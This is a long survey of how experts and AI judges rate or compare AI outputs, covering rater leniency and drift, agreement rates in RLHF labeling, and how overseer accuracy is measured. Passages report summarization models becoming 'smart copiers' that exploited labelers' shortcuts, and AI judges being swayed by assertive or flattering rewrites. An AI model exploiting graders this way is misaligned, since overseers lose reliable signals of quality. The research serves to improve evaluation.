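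$$\log \frac{P(\text{grade } c+1)}{P(\text{grade } c)} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta$ is the summary's quality, $\rho$ the rater's severity (leniency with the sign reversed), $\delta$ the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension, and $\tau_c$ the threshold between grades $c$ and $c+1$. A higher right-hand side makes the upper of the two grades more likely. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the model can allow for raters who readily move from 3 to 4 but hardly ever give a 5. The model has no term for stretch. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) also discusses centrality, the habit of staying near the middle of the scale. Its worked example corrects the ratings in OpenAI's summarization data for severity.

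Describing the levels in words should bring experts' standards closer together. The WMT 2022 slider had ticks numbered from 0 to 6, four of them labeled: nonsense (0), some meaning preserved, most meaning preserved, and perfect meaning and grammar (6). All the differences above arose despite these labels. Every annotator saw them, so we can't tell how much worse the ratings would have been without them. The instructions also left open whether to stay close to the ticks or use the space between them, and annotators could reasonably do either. Knowles and Lo suggest training annotators with example translations, each with a short description of its errors and the range of scores it should get.

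The English–Japanese annotators also disagreed about which translations were better, and rescaling their scores can't fix that. The median rank correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.25, and for one pair it was slightly negative. Hana and Leo, who differ only in leniency and stretch, would have a correlation of 1.

### Yes/no criteria

Much of the disagreement so far comes from asking for a single grade for the whole output. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), members of the public read or listened to chatbot answers and rated each one on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect" that hid the numbers. For written answers, the reliability of one person's rating was 0.24, on a measure that is 1 when all the variation in ratings comes from the answers. Averaging the ratings of about nine people, which evens out differences in leniency, raised it to 0.74.

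Absolute judgments can be far more reliable than this. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, breaks each task into an average of 71 criteria that an output either meets or fails. A criterion might state the value that a spreadsheet should contain and how far the answer may deviate from it. For 50 tasks, three experts in the field independently checked an AI system's work without knowing which system had produced it. Any two of them agreed on 99.8% of the criteria, compared with about 58% expected by chance.

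Absolute judgments therefore don't always produce low agreement. An expert who checks whether a total is within 1% of a stated figure doesn't need a remembered standard and only marks pass or fail, which is why the researchers expected near-unanimity. They kept only the more important criteria for this test so that the experts would spend their time on substance.

An overseer's errors are easy to see against such a reliable reference. The benchmark's AI grader, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, disagreed with the experts' majority verdict on 3.8% of the criteria. It passed 7.1% of the criteria the experts had failed and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. Almost none of this disagreement can come from noise in the experts' verdicts. In *GDPval*, by contrast, the grader's accuracy was hard to estimate because the experts disagreed with each other.

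But people still have to decide what to check and how much each check counts, and two experts might write quite different lists for the same task. In *MKA*, an expert spent three to eight hours per task gathering the files, solving the task and writing the criteria, and a second expert reviewed the result. A list can also leave out what matters most. For the report on simulating an electric field around a catalyst, yes/no criteria would have revealed the weakness only if someone had thought to ask about the molecule's orientation. For work of that kind, researchers often still need an overall grade, with all the problems of grading against a remembered standard.

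### A standard that rises over time

A remembered standard can also change. To detect this, people must judge the same unchanged systems over a long period without knowing which systems they are judging. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* draws on 1,260,967 such votes, cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. It uses only pairs of "frozen" models, meaning dated versions the vendor had promised not to change or models with published, fixed weights.

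Their model of a vote has three quantities: the quality of each answer as the voter perceives it, $q_A$ and $q_B$, and the voter's bar $r$, the lowest quality she accepts. She votes "both bad" when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r,$$

that is, when even the better answer falls below her bar. Otherwise she picks the better answer (the model leaves ties aside). Suppose the answers have qualities 6 and 4. A voter with a bar of 5 picks A. If her bar rises to 7, she votes "both bad", though she still thinks A is better.

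The researchers compared votes on each pair of models only with votes on the same pair at other times. Within a pair, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The ranking of the models hardly moved. Between January and August 2024, the period with 92% of the votes, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, or about 14 points in total. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had a trend of 0.00 points a month, and its total change was very probably less than two points in either direction. The result is less clear for 2023, when the stronger model's share first fell by as much as nine points, but there were few votes and few models then.

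More "both bad" votes don't prove that people became stricter. Perhaps they asked harder questions, or the vendors ran the "unchanged" models differently, or the website changed, or fussier people joined. The researchers tested each possibility by checking whether the rise went away after accounting for it.

| Possible cause | What the researchers compared | Monthly rise in points |
|---|---|---|
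| Harder questions | All votes, adjusted for language, topic, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Harder questions | Only easy English questions without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Changes in how vendors ran the models | Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Only votes between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| Different voters | The same voter over time | 1.90 |
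| Different voters | The same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |

The rise persisted in every test, though some of these changes may explain part of it. Later newcomers were also stricter. For a given pair, people's very first vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both bad" for each month later that they arrived. Voters were not harsher right after seeing a strong model. This suggests that their standard builds up slowly from everything they have used, on Arena and elsewhere.

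The data don't include the text of the questions, so harder questions could explain part of the stricter voting. The "same voter" is a network address, which several people may share. Votes also can't distinguish a voter who raised her bar from one who got better at spotting flaws, which would lower $q_A$ and $q_B$ instead. And models on Arena improved almost linearly over time, so the data can't prove that better AI caused the stricter votes. Better AI is still the most natural explanation. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%).

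### Correcting the drift with frozen pairs

If all frozen pairs drift together, some can be used to correct the others. The researchers took 18 frozen models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the month-by-month drift only from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the votes on the model's own pairs. For example, if "both bad" votes rise from 20% to 29% on a model's pairs and by 8 points on the frozen pairs without it, only one point of the increase is specific to that model.

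Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to have become significantly worse, at an average of 1.40 points a month. After it, the average fell to 0.19 points, and only three models still appeared to worsen significantly. New questions kept arriving, so the frozen models answered different questions each month. The researchers note that saved questions with saved answers would be a stricter reference, because the task would then be fixed too.

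### Scoring overseers against grades from different years

Suppose experts grade 100 outputs and accept 60 of them, and an AI overseer accepts exactly the same 60. Two years later, stricter experts grade the same outputs and accept only 50 of the 60. The overseer hasn't changed, but its agreement has fallen from 100% to 90%, and it now appears to let through 10 of 50 unacceptable outputs. A new overseer that scores 93% against the later grades is therefore not necessarily worse than the old one, which scored 100% against the earlier grades.

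Pooling grades from different years can also make a consistent overseer look biased. If experts graded an old model's outputs in 2023 and a new model's outputs in 2025, the stricter standard applies only to the new model. An overseer with a constant standard would seem too generous to the new model, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it prefers the new model's style. Judging by Arena's votes in 2024, this problem should affect preferences between outputs for the same task much less.

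Arena's voters are members of the public, and specialists' standards may not rise at the same speed. Standards have more room to drift when the criterion is "good enough for a client" than when it specifies the correct total. Researchers can measure drift by having current experts regrade a sample of the old outputs without seeing the old grades. Because the outputs are the same, a consistent shift in grades must come from the experts, and researchers can adjust the older grades by that amount.

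If users now need better work than they did in 2023, a stricter standard is the right one for an overseer that approves outputs today. But to find out whether overseers have improved since 2023, researchers have to score the old and new ones against the same standard.

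## How experts compare two outputs and how often they agree

An expert who compares two summaries has both in front of her, so she doesn't need to remember a standard. In the simple model of the last section, her choice depends on whether this difference is positive or negative:

$$\text{rating}_A - \text{rating}_B = \text{stretch} \times (\text{quality}_A - \text{quality}_B) + \text{noise}$$

When an expert compares two outputs, her leniency adds the same amount to both ratings, so it doesn't affect which one she prefers. The same is true if standards rise over the years, as the Chatbot Arena votes suggested they do.

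Stretch still matters because it determines how large a difference in quality appears relative to the noise. Suppose Hana and Leo, the strict and the lenient expert from the last section, each misjudge every output by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. If two outputs differ by 2 units of quality, Hana sees a gap of 2 points and picks the better output 92% of the time. Leo, whose stretch is half of Hana's, sees a gap of 1 point and picks it 76% of the time.

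Differences in what experts value don't cancel out either. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked AI-written research reports and also judged each report's relevance, coverage and citations. One expert's rankings mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Two such experts could each judge consistently and still disagree about a thorough report with poor citations.

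Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) chose comparisons after trying ratings. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they report that people in early experiments struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for a number. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers.

### What comparisons cost

An expert has to read two outputs to give one verdict, and $n$ outputs make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Ten outputs therefore need ten absolute ratings, but 45 comparisons to cover every pair. If a different expert judged each pair, the experts would do 90 readings in total instead of ten.

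Researchers can save reading time by showing one expert several outputs at once. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four outputs, so that they read the prompt only once. Each choice gives a preference for three of the six pairs, those between the winner and each other output. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked for a full ranking of four to nine outputs, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise preferences.

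Ranking nine outputs produces 36 preferences, but these give less information than 36 separate judgments because misreading one output can affect all eight of its comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a related problem in training. When they mixed all the preferences together as separate examples, their model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they kept the preferences from each ranking together.

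Long outputs are expensive to compare even with this saving. Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, at an average wage of $31 an hour. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, so comparing 600 pairs took at least 300 hours.

### Agreement in reinforcement learning from human feedback

Much of what we know about agreement comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training method, people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train an AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Most of these people were paid labelers rather than subject experts, but the researchers often judged some pairs too.

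Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI found fairly low agreement. When choosing the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They agreed with the labelers on 46% of choices between summaries and 38% of choices about which text sounded most positive. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, these three figures become 47%, 28% and 17%. The researchers also noticed that some labelers quickly checked a summary's accuracy by looking for sentences copied from the original. The trained models became "smart copiers", and labelers preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people.

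Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took much more care with their labelers. The researchers trained them on shared examples, explained their own choices, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labelers saw two summaries of a Reddit post and, without having read the post, wrote down what each seemed to mean. They then marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The researchers calculated agreement only from which summary each person preferred and left out pairs on which either person was indifferent, so chance agreement was 50%.

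On pairs of summaries from one model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error two percentage points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error four points). The difference is too small to show that the labelers were more reliable than the researchers. Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the pairs, but they were then no longer judging independently. The 95% therefore measures how often they could settle on one view, and is little evidence of how reliable a single verdict is.

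Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This helps estimate how high a perfect overseer could score, which *GDPval*'s similar figure of 71% left open. If all pairs were equally hard and everyone erred independently, a majority of three would agree with a researcher on 78% of pairs. If people instead disagreed only on pairs where everyone chooses at random, agreement would stay at 72%. The observed 77% is much closer to the first case, so an overseer could probably score well above 72% against single verdicts like these, although only part of the data had three labels per pair.

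Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover as many pairs as possible. That makes sense for training, but it is riskier in a reference for overseers, because noisy labels pull an overseer's score towards 50%. Adding more pairs makes the score more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

Later projects covered a wider range of tasks. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test evidently wasn't needed for high agreement.

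Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found lower agreement at Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On about 320 pairs, crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, even though the dataset excluded the weakest preferences. The researchers suspected that this sample was unusually hard. Their largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. An AI overseer can thus do slightly better than the individual people it learned from, probably because their random errors partly average out.

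Asking more specific questions can also increase agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they made one overall comparison. When they compared helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. To make an overall comparison, each person has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and people can disagree about that even if they see the same strengths and flaws.

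### Agreement depends on how far apart the outputs are

These percentages are hard to compare because the projects used different pairs. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from Stiennon and colleagues' data. Twenty-two people compared two summaries of a post about planning a road trip and split 11 to 11. For two summaries of a post about dating a married man, the vote was 22 to 0. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends partly on the pair, because people agree more when one output is clearly better.

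With the same noise as before, Hana and Leo agree on 52% of pairs whose quality differs by half a unit, 72% of pairs that differ by 2 units, and 98% of pairs that differ by 6. Their reliability is the same in each case, so a researcher could report almost any agreement rate for them by choosing which pairs they compare.

Real data show the same pattern. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from one trained model, and about 80% of the easiest, where one came from a model and the other from a person. Hwang and colleagues compared how often their experts agreed on the two closest of six AI systems and on two very different ones, and did the same for an AI judge. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, sorts 2,990 human preferences by the gap between an AI judge's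 scores for the two versions.

| Source | Whose verdicts | Close pairs | Distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 65% | 80% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Experts with each other | 55.3% | 73.1% |
| Hwang and colleagues | AI judge with experts | 43.4% | 83.7% |
| *ReFigBench* | AI judge with human annotators | 46.7% | 87.0% |

When the two systems being compared were close, Hwang and colleagues' AI judge agreed with the experts much less often than the experts agreed with each other. When the systems were far apart, it agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other. *ReFigBench* instead measures distance by the judge's own scores, and found that the judge's choice was of little use when it gave the two versions nearly the same score.

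Very high agreement can mean that the pairs were easy to judge. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged which of two captions better fitted an image, and on average any two of them agreed 95% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to large differences in quality between the captions in many pairs.

Experts agree much less when they judge difficult work. Three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. A chance-corrected coefficient similar to Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these verdicts, but the majority votes in Stiennon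 and colleagues' data suggest a good model could exceed it.

In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared AI-generated research ideas and agreed about overall quality 56.8% of the time on the 3,888 pairs that at least two of them judged. Hwang and colleagues report a similar 55.0% across all six systems. They counted a tie against a win as a disagreement, whereas Stiennon and colleagues dropped indifferent verdicts, so the gap between 55% and 73% doesn't show that the experts were less reliable than the summary researchers. Experts who often disagree on single pairs can still produce a stable ranking of systems. In *Ideation Arena*, rankings recalculated with a random half of the experts had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking.

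An expert's agreement with her own earlier judgments is easier to interpret than agreement between experts, because differences in taste between people don't affect it. *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare AI answers about the scientific literature, had experts judge some pairs again after at least two weeks and found their preferences stable. If experts repeat their own judgments but disagree with each other, they probably value different things, and clearer criteria may help more than asking them to judge more carefully.

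### Which pairs should test an overseer

Two overseers with the same agreement rate can differ in which pairs they get wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated AI judges that all picked the human's choice on exactly 60% of pairs. Some spread their mistakes evenly across the pairs, while others made more of them on pairs far apart in quality. The rankings got much worse as more of the mistakes fell on distant pairs, even though the judges made fewer mistakes on close ones. Errors on distant pairs do more harm because they can put a poor output near the top, while errors on close pairs can at most swap two nearly equal outputs.

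They then tested six small AI models on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and on 200 graded student essays. Each model compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B picked the same text both times for only 22% of pairs, and GPT-5.4-nano for 78%. Yet their final rankings were about equally close to the teachers', with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma was consistent on only 9% of the closest quarter of pairs but on 46% of the most distant quarter, which was enough to recover most of the ranking.

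Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For the closest quarter, the correlation was 0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only twelve cases. Brocai and Becker recommend reporting results by the distance between outputs, which seems right to me as a general rule for overseers. But which distance matters depends on the job. An overseer that ranks a wide range of work mainly needs to get distant pairs right, while one that picks the best of four similar drafts needs to get close pairs right.

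Close pairs also become more common as AI systems improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both answers were good. They suggest this is because sophisticated answers are harder to tell apart, good pairs tend to have similar scores, and their training data contained few such answers. An overseer's agreement with experts can therefore fall just because the outputs have improved.

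Discarding contested pairs would raise agreement but lose information. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set with a wide range of agreement gave the most accurate model, ahead of the set with the highest agreement, and the set with the lowest agreement gave the least accurate. A reference is better if it keeps the contested pairs and records how the votes split, because an overseer that goes against a 22–0 vote has almost certainly made a mistake, while one that picks either summary after an 11–11 vote has not.

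### Whether comparison draws attention to the surface

A side-by-side view makes differences easy to see, including ones that don't matter. If one report sounds more confident than another, a reader may notice the tone before a missing result. Two studies tested whether this happens to AI judges.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, had AI judges either compare two answers or score each one separately. When the answers were scored separately, the one with the higher score won. The study used 319 misleading pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't, and 1,131 human judgments of ordinary pairs. The table gives the percentage of the AI judges' verdicts that matched the human preference.

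| AI judge | Misleading pairs, scored separately | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 36 | 52 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 68 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 55 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 52 | 69 |

The four GPT judges did better with separate scores on the misleading pairs and with comparisons on the ordinary ones. A fifth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with separate scores on both. Equal scores counted as ties, which might explain part of the result on ordinary pairs. But the GPT judges also did better with comparisons, by about 4 to 12 percentage points, on 358 other pairs where ties were not an option.

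GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36% is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it must have favored the misleading answers. Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weaknesses of the answer the judge then chose.

They also tried having the judge assess each answer separately in words before comparing them. One prompt asked for an example of artificial intelligence. GPT-3.5 Turbo at first chose an answer that listed many applications over one that described a single robotic vacuum cleaner, because the list was broader. After assessing the answers separately, it switched to the vacuum cleaner answer because the list didn't give the one example requested. On all the misleading pairs, this method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36% to 54%, but GPT-4o's stayed at 86%. On ordinary pairs, accuracy changed by three percentage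 points or less.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers each of four open-weight AI judges preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers, but in only 9% when they scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

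Part of this gap may arise because separate scores rarely distinguish between answers. When two answers followed every formatting instruction equally well, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, and direct comparisons only 2% to 7%. A judge that usually gives tied scores won't often switch its preference from one answer to the other. But ties can't be the whole explanation, because separate scores also held up better on pairs with a right answer. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answer that broke instructions more assertive, the accuracy of comparisons fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two of the three instructions. Separate scores remained about as accurate as before.

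In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored two sets of answers separately, and the average gap was only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale. It still picked winners when it compared the answers directly, but on many questions the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. A judge that is forced to choose can therefore look decisive when it has hardly any basis for a preference.

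Developers of AI overseers should therefore test the format they plan to use, and include some outputs that look better than they are. This matters most if other AI systems learn from the overseer's verdicts, since they may learn to write in whatever style the overseer prefers. When Tripathi and colleagues had the answers of three low-ranked models rewritten to sound more assertive, the models rose considerably in the ranking under direct comparison. We don't know how large the problem is in current systems. All the judges in the two studies are old by now, and in Jeong and colleagues' results the disadvantage of direct comparison on misleading pairs shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o.

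Neither study shows that human experts should stop comparing outputs, because neither had people judge the same outputs in both formats. Jeong and colleagues treated human preferences as the right answers, so they assumed that people can look beyond superficial features. They cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by considering only part of the information, but a tired expert could do the same when rating a single report.

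People's preferences sometimes reflect surface features. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, adjusting for length lowered the share of people who preferred the best model's summaries to human-written ones by about five percentage points, to around 65%. But longer summaries can contain more of what matters, so preferring them isn't necessarily a bias. People who prefer a longer summary or an answer full of links might also give it a higher absolute rating.

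Some projects have people consider each output separately before comparing them. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers wrote down what each summary meant, and Hwang and colleagues' experts read each report individually before ranking the three. This resembles the method that helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it adds little work when people have to read the outputs anyway. Researchers need to have people judge the same outputs both ways to find out whether comparing makes experts more superficial than rating does.

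## What happens when the same outputs are judged both ways

Many researchers choose comparisons because they expect people to agree more when comparing outputs than when rating them. The agreement figures in the last two sections can't confirm this, because each project used different outputs and different people. Several researchers have tested it properly by having people judge the same outputs in both formats. Most of their raters were students or crowdworkers, but one study used professional translators and another used art experts.

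Having an expert compare two outputs cancels her leniency but not the random noise in her judgments. She can also prefer one output by a margin too small to change its grade. Beyond these two advantages, comparing is more reliable than grading only if seeing the outputs together also makes her judgment of each one less noisy.

### Students judging translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected both kinds of judgment on 800 machine translations from TED talks. Two systems had translated the same 400 German sentences into English. The researchers chose pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed clearly in quality by an automatic measure. Sixteen students fluent in both languages rated the translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and fourteen compared the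 pairs and could state no preference. A quarter of the material appeared twice so that the researchers could measure how consistent each student's judgments were.

| Judgments | Alpha between students | Alpha for the same student at another time |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardized for each student | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Preferences | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Standardized ratings, 8 most consistent students | 0.51 | 0.55 |
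| Preferences, 5 most consistent students | 0.39 | 0.73 |

The students agreed with each other about equally in both formats. Standardizing the ratings raised agreement on them from 0.23 to 0.28, a statistically significant increase. This put ratings slightly ahead of preferences, but the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant.

Students repeated their own preferences more reliably than their own ratings (0.51 against 0.40), though with so few students the difference could be chance (p = 0.16). If the difference is real, each student had steady preferences that the others didn't share. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that pairs give people more to disagree about. When they dropped the most contested items, keeping at least 70% of all items, alpha rose from 0.24 to 0.35 for preferences but only from 0.28 to 0.32 for standardized ratings. The students who compared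 translations had trouble with pairs that were similar or similarly bad, while those who gave ratings found it hard to weigh different kinds of error against each other.

However, the two alphas measure slightly different things. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, and students raised the alpha for ratings when they agreed in giving low ratings to both translations of a hard sentence. A preference reflects only the difference between two translations of the same sentence. Equal alphas therefore don't prove that ratings identify the better translation as well as preferences do.

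The researchers also trained reward models on the two kinds of judgment and tested them on 1,314 other translations. A good model gives low scores to translations that need many edits to match a human one, so its scores should correlate negatively with the number of edits. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on preferences. The ratings model also improved a translation system more. It raised the system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.0 to 28.1, while the preference model raised it to 27.8.

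The students' reliability probably explains little of this advantage. When Kreutzer and colleagues removed human error by replacing the students' judgments with computed scores, there was still a gap, with correlations of −0.26 for ratings and −0.13 for preferences. More likely, ratings carry more information or are easier to learn from, at least with so little data.

### When most outputs have no fault to rank

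In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) found that whether rating or ranking works better can depend on which quality people judge. They took 100 news articles with five summaries each, four by AI systems and one by a person. Crowdworkers either rated each summary from 1 to 7 or ranked the five from best to worst, without ties. Some judged coherence and others judged repetition. Each task had sixty workers, and three of them judged each summary.

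| Quality and format | Alpha for single summaries | Split-half reliability of system scores |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition, rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Ranking nearly doubled alpha for coherence but lowered it for repetition. The coherence ratings were spread over the scale, so there were real differences to rank. For repetition, most ratings were 7, which meant no repetition at all. Suppose one of five summaries is repetitive and the other four are faultless. Two careful people can agree on all five ratings. But if they have to rank the summaries, they can reliably agree only on the four pairs that include the repetitive one. They have to guess on the other six and will agree on about half of those, so on average they agree on 7 of 10 pairs. Crowdworkers complained that the summaries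 were hard to rank because most of them avoided repetition well. A tie option would have removed some of this guessing, so the lower alpha for repetition is partly due to forced ranking rather than comparison itself.

The last column of the table measures how consistent the systems' average scores are. Steen and Markert randomly split the judgments into two halves that shared neither people nor articles, calculated each system's average score in each half, and correlated the two sets of scores, repeating this 1,000 times. The average correlation was above 0.9 in every case, because random disagreements about single summaries mostly cancel out in an average over many. However, there were only five systems, and some were clearly better than others.

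A reference like this can therefore be good enough to test whether an overseer ranks AI systems correctly and still be poor for testing its verdicts on single summaries. Steen and Markert found that, for ranking systems on a fixed budget, it is better to collect one judgment on each of many summaries than several on each of a few. Testing an overseer's verdicts on single summaries requires several judgments per summary.

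### Professional translators

To avoid comparing two different kinds of alpha, researchers can convert the absolute judgments into preferences and measure agreement on the same pairs. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, where professional translators judged machine translations of news in three ways. They marked and classified the errors in one translation at a time, did the same with two translations side by side, or said which of two was better on a five-step scale with a middle option for "about the same". The error marks give each translation an absolute score, with serious errors counting more. The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats, and the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

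Agreement (alpha) for Chinese to English was 0.218 when errors were marked one translation at a time and 0.238 with plain comparison. For English to German, it was 0.235 and 0.240. Song and colleagues present this as higher agreement for comparison, but a gain this small would barely change how an overseer scores. The Chinese–English figures exclude every passage judged by one translator whose marks were outliers, which reduced the data from 377 passages to 220.

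Marking errors side by side helped more, raising alpha to 0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to German. The likely reason is that two translations often contain the same error. If a translator marks it in one and misses it in the other, the scores differ even though both translations contain it. For Chinese to English, translators marked such shared errors consistently 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 68% when they saw both. For English to German, this rose from 45% to 79%.

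Seeing two outputs together made the translators' judgments of each less noisy, but mainly when they also had to find and mark the errors. Plain comparison might lose some of this benefit because people have to weigh accuracy against style in a single verdict, but Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

### Art experts and the number of comparisons

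The clearest result from subject experts in favour of comparison comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with five experts assigned to the 50 paintings in each of three genres. For each of five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, they first rated every painting from 1 to 5 and later compared paintings in pairs, with a tie option. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking of the 50 paintings and used Kendall's W to measure how similar the five experts' rankings were. W is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality.

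But the experts made far more comparisons than ratings. For each quality, an expert rated 50 paintings once each and compared 612 pairs, so each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons. In all, the experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on ratings. The researchers turned the comparisons into scores with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players from their wins and losses. Combining about 24 comparisons per painting cancels much of the random error, so the experts' rankings would agree more closely even if a single comparison were no more reliable than a single rating.

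Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into preferences on the same 612 pairs and measured agreement pair by pair. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.373 for the experts' own comparisons and 0.309 for the converted ratings. They say this controlled for the number of judgments, but the 612 converted preferences still come from only 50 ratings. The method does remove the benefit of averaging, since each comparison counts as a single verdict, so the result is decent evidence that one comparison by these experts was somewhat more reliable than the difference between two of their ratings.

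Some of the remaining gap may be due to the coarse scale. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 81% of all ratings, so at least three in ten of that expert's pairs must have been ties. The order of the tasks could also have helped comparisons, because every expert rated the paintings before comparing them. On the other hand, the researchers gave the raters unusually good support by showing them example paintings for each level of the scale, which they could look at again at any time.

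Spending the same amount of expert time on ratings by more experts might have worked as well as pairwise comparisons, or better. The study didn't test this, but three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half in total and had a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours, and the ranking based on them had an average correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, since three experts make up more of a panel of five than one does.

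### Studies with members of the public

*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) used a more balanced design. Each of 100 crowdworkers judged how human-like an animated speaker's movements were in the same ten pairs of videos, once in each format, with the first format chosen at random. The reliability of an average over 12 people was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. For a single person, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings.

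Both differences were statistically significant, so comparison did better here. But the first coefficient counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently more lenient than another, and the researchers didn't standardize the ratings. Standardizing raised the translation students' agreement on ratings and might have narrowed the gap here too.

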